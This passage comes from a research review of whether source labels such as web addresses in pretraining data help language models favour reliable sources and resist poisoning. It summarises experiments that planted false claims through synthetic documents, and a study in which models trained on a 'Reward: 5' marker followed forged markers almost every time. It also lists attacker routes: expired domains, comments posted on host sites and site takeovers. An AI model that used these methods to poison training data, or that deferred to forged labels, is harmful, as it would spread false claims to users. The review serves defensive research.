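None of these pretraining studies reports testing which claims a model learns when good and bad websites conflict. The closest result is on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human misconceptions. Gao and colleagues found that labeling training pages with their web addresses raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5. But each score came from one training run and at most 1,000 questions, so chance could explain much of the difference. Choosing better training pages without labels raised the score nearly as much, to 37.8.

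The researchers also put web addresses in front of the test questions. On a test of common-sense knowledge, a trivia site's address raised the score from 54.7 to 60.9, while 4chan's lowered it to 53.6. The model had learned to associate addresses with kinds of text. This doesn't show that it had learned fewer false claims from 4chan, since it may only have been imitating what people write there. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved results on some tests, so a site with a trustworthy name might gain some credibility before it has published anything.

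*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that models favor credible sources. The researchers trained models on AI-written documents that supported one false claim, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none. The model learned the false claim about equally well each time. Replacing technical language with everyday wording made the model learn the claim less well on some tests, but consistency between documents and direct repetition of the claim mattered more.

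This result is compatible with the alias experiment. The documents named institutions in their text instead of carrying a consistent label, and nothing in the training data showed which institutions were accurate. The documents also all agreed, so the model never had to choose between a credible source and a dubious one. The researchers normally used 40,000 documents per claim, although 2,000 to 10,000 were usually enough to make a model adopt the claim. So much repetition might have hidden a modest effect of credibility.

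Models acquire preferences among sources from ordinary training, but these preferences are useful only if the preferred sources are reliable. Khan et al. (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that the preferences can outweigh what a text says and can persist even when a prompt tells the model to avoid them. They call for research into how training creates these preferences.

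A correct estimate of a source's reliability helps only if the model uses it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates failure to estimate reliability from failure to use the estimate. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) shows the second failure by telling Gemma and Qwen models exactly how reliable a source is. On questions with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so the voting formula from truth discovery gives it a weight of ln[(3 × 0.25)/0.75], or zero. Under the same formula, a source that is never right should count against its own answer. The models moved toward the source's answer in both cases.

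Models also vary widely in how they respond to a source's stated reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often models followed a source that gave a wrong answer. When the prompt described the source as 90% reliable instead of 20%, the rate rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for Gemma but only from 7.4% to 9.6% for GPT-5.4. Both studies put the information in the prompt, so they are more relevant to live search than to training.

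Present evidence suggests that training can teach a model to favor a reliable source in artificial data, but nobody seems to have shown that web addresses have this effect in pretraining.

### Whether labels protect against poisoning

No published experiment appears to have put poisoned documents into labelled pretraining data and measured whether the labels reduced the damage. Labels could even increase the damage, because if they help a model learn more from each document, it may also learn more from the false ones.

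Training a model on accurate labels may also make it follow forged ones. In the closest test of this, Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which a note reading "Reward: 5" always marked the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time. Models trained on the same questions without notes did so 12–16% of the time.

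The labelled models still averaged 72–78% without any note, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. A nonsense word worked as well as "Reward" in training. Telling the models to ignore the note hardly helped, and two of them still followed the note at least 97% of the time.

The models relied more on the note when it had been right more often in training. On a set of science questions, a model trained with a note that was right half the time followed a misleading note in 5.3% of cases, compared with 94.6% after training with a note that was always right. This fits the alias experiment, where the model also followed a label more closely when that label had been a better predictor of accuracy. An attacker therefore gains more by obtaining a label that has been dependable.

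The notes marked individual answers and were visible during the test, unlike a web address that appears only in training. The result therefore applies most directly to systems that attach credibility labels to pages during live search. Jia and Wu do not claim that anyone has moved such labels in a deployed system.

A web address is harder to forge than a note, because the crawler records where it found the page. But an attacker can buy an expired domain and use its address, or post on someone else's site. The comments that Graf and colleagues studied would enter training under the host site's address. A single label for the whole page would cover both a newspaper's article and a stranger's comment below it, so developers would need to label the two separately.

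There also appears to be no test of a source that becomes unreliable between updates. Replay could slow a model's adjustment to the change. Suppose someone takes over a site after 50 monthly crawls, and the developer reserves half of each update for older crawls, as in one version of TiC-LM. If the site supplies the same amount of text to every crawl, half of its text in the next update will date from before the takeover. A year later, the share will still be about 41%. The old pages would help the model retain true claims, but they would also keep training it to associate the address with accurate text while the new owner publishes false claims there.

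After the takeover, a developer could give the site's new pages a different label, or lower the site's score if the labels were credibility ratings. This depends on someone noticing the takeover, and it would affect only later training.
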